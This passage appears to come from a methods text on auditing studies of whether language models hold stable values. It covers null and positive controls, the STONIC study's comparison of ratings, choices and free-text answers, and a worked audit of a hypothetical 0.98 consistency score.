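Null models cost almost nothing when the answers are single letters. When the pipeline codes long replies, the researcher can randomly reassign real replies to different dilemmas, but she has to pay to have them coded again. Passing the test doesn't prove the pipeline is sound. A model that always picks the longer option also has no values, but testing the three respondents wouldn't show whether the pipeline mistakes that habit for values.

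### Why a late shuffle misses the problem

Researchers often test a score by shuffling the data just before the last calculation, which can make a circular result look more convincing. In the preregistered plan that was still circular, the researcher dropped every theme on which the model favoured honesty in one setting and privacy in the other. A model that chose by coin flip then had a correlation of about 0.67 between the two settings across the remaining 50 themes.

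Suppose she tests this by randomly re-pairing the hospital and school scores of those 50 themes. The shuffled correlations will average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A result of 0.67 is almost five standard deviations away, so it will be highly significant on this test. But shuffling destroys the matches that the filter created, so she would wrongly attribute those matches to the model.

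If she shuffles all 100 themes first and then applies the filter, the shuffled correlations will average about 0.67 too, so her result will correctly look ordinary. The null data should enter at the start of the pipeline and go through every later step that depends on the answers, including exclusions, mergers and the choice of score.

### A respondent with known values

A pipeline that never reports stable values would pass every null test. The researcher therefore also needs a positive control, a respondent whose values are stable by design, to check that the pipeline can detect stable values.

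Suppose a simulated respondent always ranks honesty first, then privacy, care and obedience. In each dilemma, whether set in a hospital or a school, it has a 70% chance of picking the higher-ranked value. With ten dilemmas for each pair of values, the centred cosine between its hospital and school profiles would average about 0.80. With three per pair, the average would be only about 0.50, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the respondent's values change with the setting.

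The real model in the example also scored 0.80, matching a respondent with perfectly stable priorities. But with only four values, a respondent that answered by coin flip would score 0.80 or higher in about one run in ten. The study is too small to distinguish stable priorities from random answers, and the researcher could have found this out before testing the model.

A researcher can also build positive controls from real models. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, using pairs of replies labelled by which one a judge committed to that value would prefer. A sound pipeline should detect the intended value in such a model. But another language model supplied the labels, so a failure to detect the value could come from the training data. A check that takes less work is to include outcomes with an obvious order, like the ladders that Ajayi and colleagues used, in an ordinary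 test.

The main weakness of simulated respondents is that they behave exactly as the scoring method assumes. A pipeline may recover a fixed ranking perfectly and still miss a model that consistently puts honesty first in hospitals and privacy first in schools. A researcher who wants to detect that pattern should also simulate a respondent that has it.

### Keeping different measures apart

A study can pass all these checks and still mislead readers if it combines different kinds of answers into one profile. STONIC, by Chetvergov and colleagues, keeps them separate. The researchers tested 35 configurations of open models (20 trained to follow instructions and 15 base models) in four ways, using 5,144 situations from four existing collections, two of them by Chiu and co-authors.

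- **Ratings:** the model saw one suggested response at a time and said how closely it matched its own thoughts.
- **Conflict choices:** it chose between two suggested responses, in both orders.
- **Spontaneous text:** it wrote its own answer without seeing any suggestions.
- **Later choices:** it chose between its own answer and each suggested response, again in both orders.

Before looking at the answers, the researchers set conditions for reporting a result. A configuration needed usable data for at least 80% of the situations in every collection. The effect also had to remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, go in the same direction in at least three collections, and stay positive when they left out any one collection.

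Of the 35 configurations, 17 gave enough usable ratings and choices to calculate an effect. The other 18 were mostly base models. Ratings predicted conflict choices in all 17, and ten met every condition. The median score among those ten was 0.23 above the chance level of 0.50. A reader needs both proportions, ten of 17 and ten of 35, because both are accurate.

The link was weaker for spontaneous text. The researchers used a language model to identify ten basic values in the responses and compared the resulting rankings. The median rank correlation between ratings and conflict choices was 0.73. For spontaneous text, it was 0.50 with choices, 0.43 with ratings, and only 0.04 with a standard human values questionnaire. None of the comparisons involving value labels met the conditions, because the labelling model found no values in almost half of the spontaneous answers.

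A dependency audit suggests that the drop from 0.73 to 0.43 partly reflects the method. In three of the four collections, each situation has only two suggested responses. The researchers built the rating and choice profiles from the same value labels for those two responses, so the profiles for one situation must point in exactly the same direction or in opposite directions. A wrong label affects both profiles equally and can't reduce their match. Spontaneous answers are labelled separately, so errors in their labels can reduce the match. Labelling was a source of error, since three human annotators agreed only moderately on 200 of these answers (Fleiss' kappa was 0.42).

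The strongest result was for later choices, where the 17 configurations that met the conditions had a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the suggested response) to 1 (always choosing their own answer). The researchers counted a choice as zero if it changed when they reversed the order, and kept the zeros in the average. This is solid evidence that models prefer their own answers, but weaker evidence of stable values, because the models could be responding to style or detail.

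Option position affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten leaned towards the option labelled A and eight away from it, and the share of A choices ranged from 39% to 66%. The median was close to 50%, so an average over models would have hidden the effect.

Chetvergov and colleagues also combined several measures into an exploratory ranking of the models. The ranking barely changed when they labeled the values with a different method, with rank correlations of at least 0.966. They point out that this doesn't validate the labels, because every version of the ranking includes the same ratings and choices.

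The study required 27,944 requests per configuration, even before the later choices. The researchers asked each question once at temperature 0, so they didn't measure how answers vary between runs, and they tested no proprietary models. Their conclusion is suitably narrow. They conclude that the models behave consistently in some respects, but that the evidence doesn't support a single value profile that holds across all four kinds of answer.

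### Auditing a score of 0.98

A hypothetical paper reports that "Model X" has stable values, with a consistency of 0.98 between hospital and school dilemmas. The model made forced choices between eight values at temperature 0. Each pair of values appeared in 20 dilemmas per setting, so each value was at stake in 140 dilemmas per setting. The authors calculated how often each value won in each setting, with rates from about 0.2 to 0.8. The consistency score is the raw cosine between the two settings' profiles of win rates.

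An auditor asks for the prompts, all the answers and a list of what informed each choice. She then reruns the analysis.

| What she asks | What she learns | What she reruns | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a respondent without values score? | The authors didn't check | The whole pipeline on coin flips, then on "always the first option" | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Does the score include a shared average? | Yes | The same profiles, centred | 0.86 |
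| Which data informed the value labels? | The authors merged 20 labels into eight after comparing the settings | The eight labels, unchanged, on new families of dilemmas | 0.70 |
| Could the pipeline detect stable values? | The authors didn't check | A simulated respondent with similar but fixed priorities | 0.96 |
| What happened to unusable answers? | The authors dropped 15% for each value | Best- and worst-case bounds | Some values can no longer be ranked |

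The 0.98 in the first row is not evidence of stable values, because both respondents without values scored higher. The 0.70 is better evidence, since a coin-flipping respondent would reach it in only about 3% of runs. But it is well below the 0.96 that fixed priorities would produce, so some of the model's priorities probably change between settings.

The bounds show which parts of the ranking are secure. In hospitals, care won 80% of the usable answers and obedience won 20%. Allowing for the missing answers, care won between 68% and 83%, and obedience between 17% and 32%, so care is clearly ahead. The ranges for privacy (56% to 71%) and honesty (49% to 64%) overlap, so their order is uncertain.

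The authors reply that they ran the study three times and got the same ranking. The auditor gives this little weight because the prompts were identical. *Mind the Gap* notes that its rankings are highly stable across identical runs because it used settings that remove most randomness. The auditor instead rewords the new dilemmas twice and gets 0.68 and 0.72, which supports the lower figure.

The results still support the claim that when this version of Model X must choose between two options, it ranks eight values in a broadly similar order in hospital and school dilemmas, and ranks care well above obedience in the hospital dilemmas.
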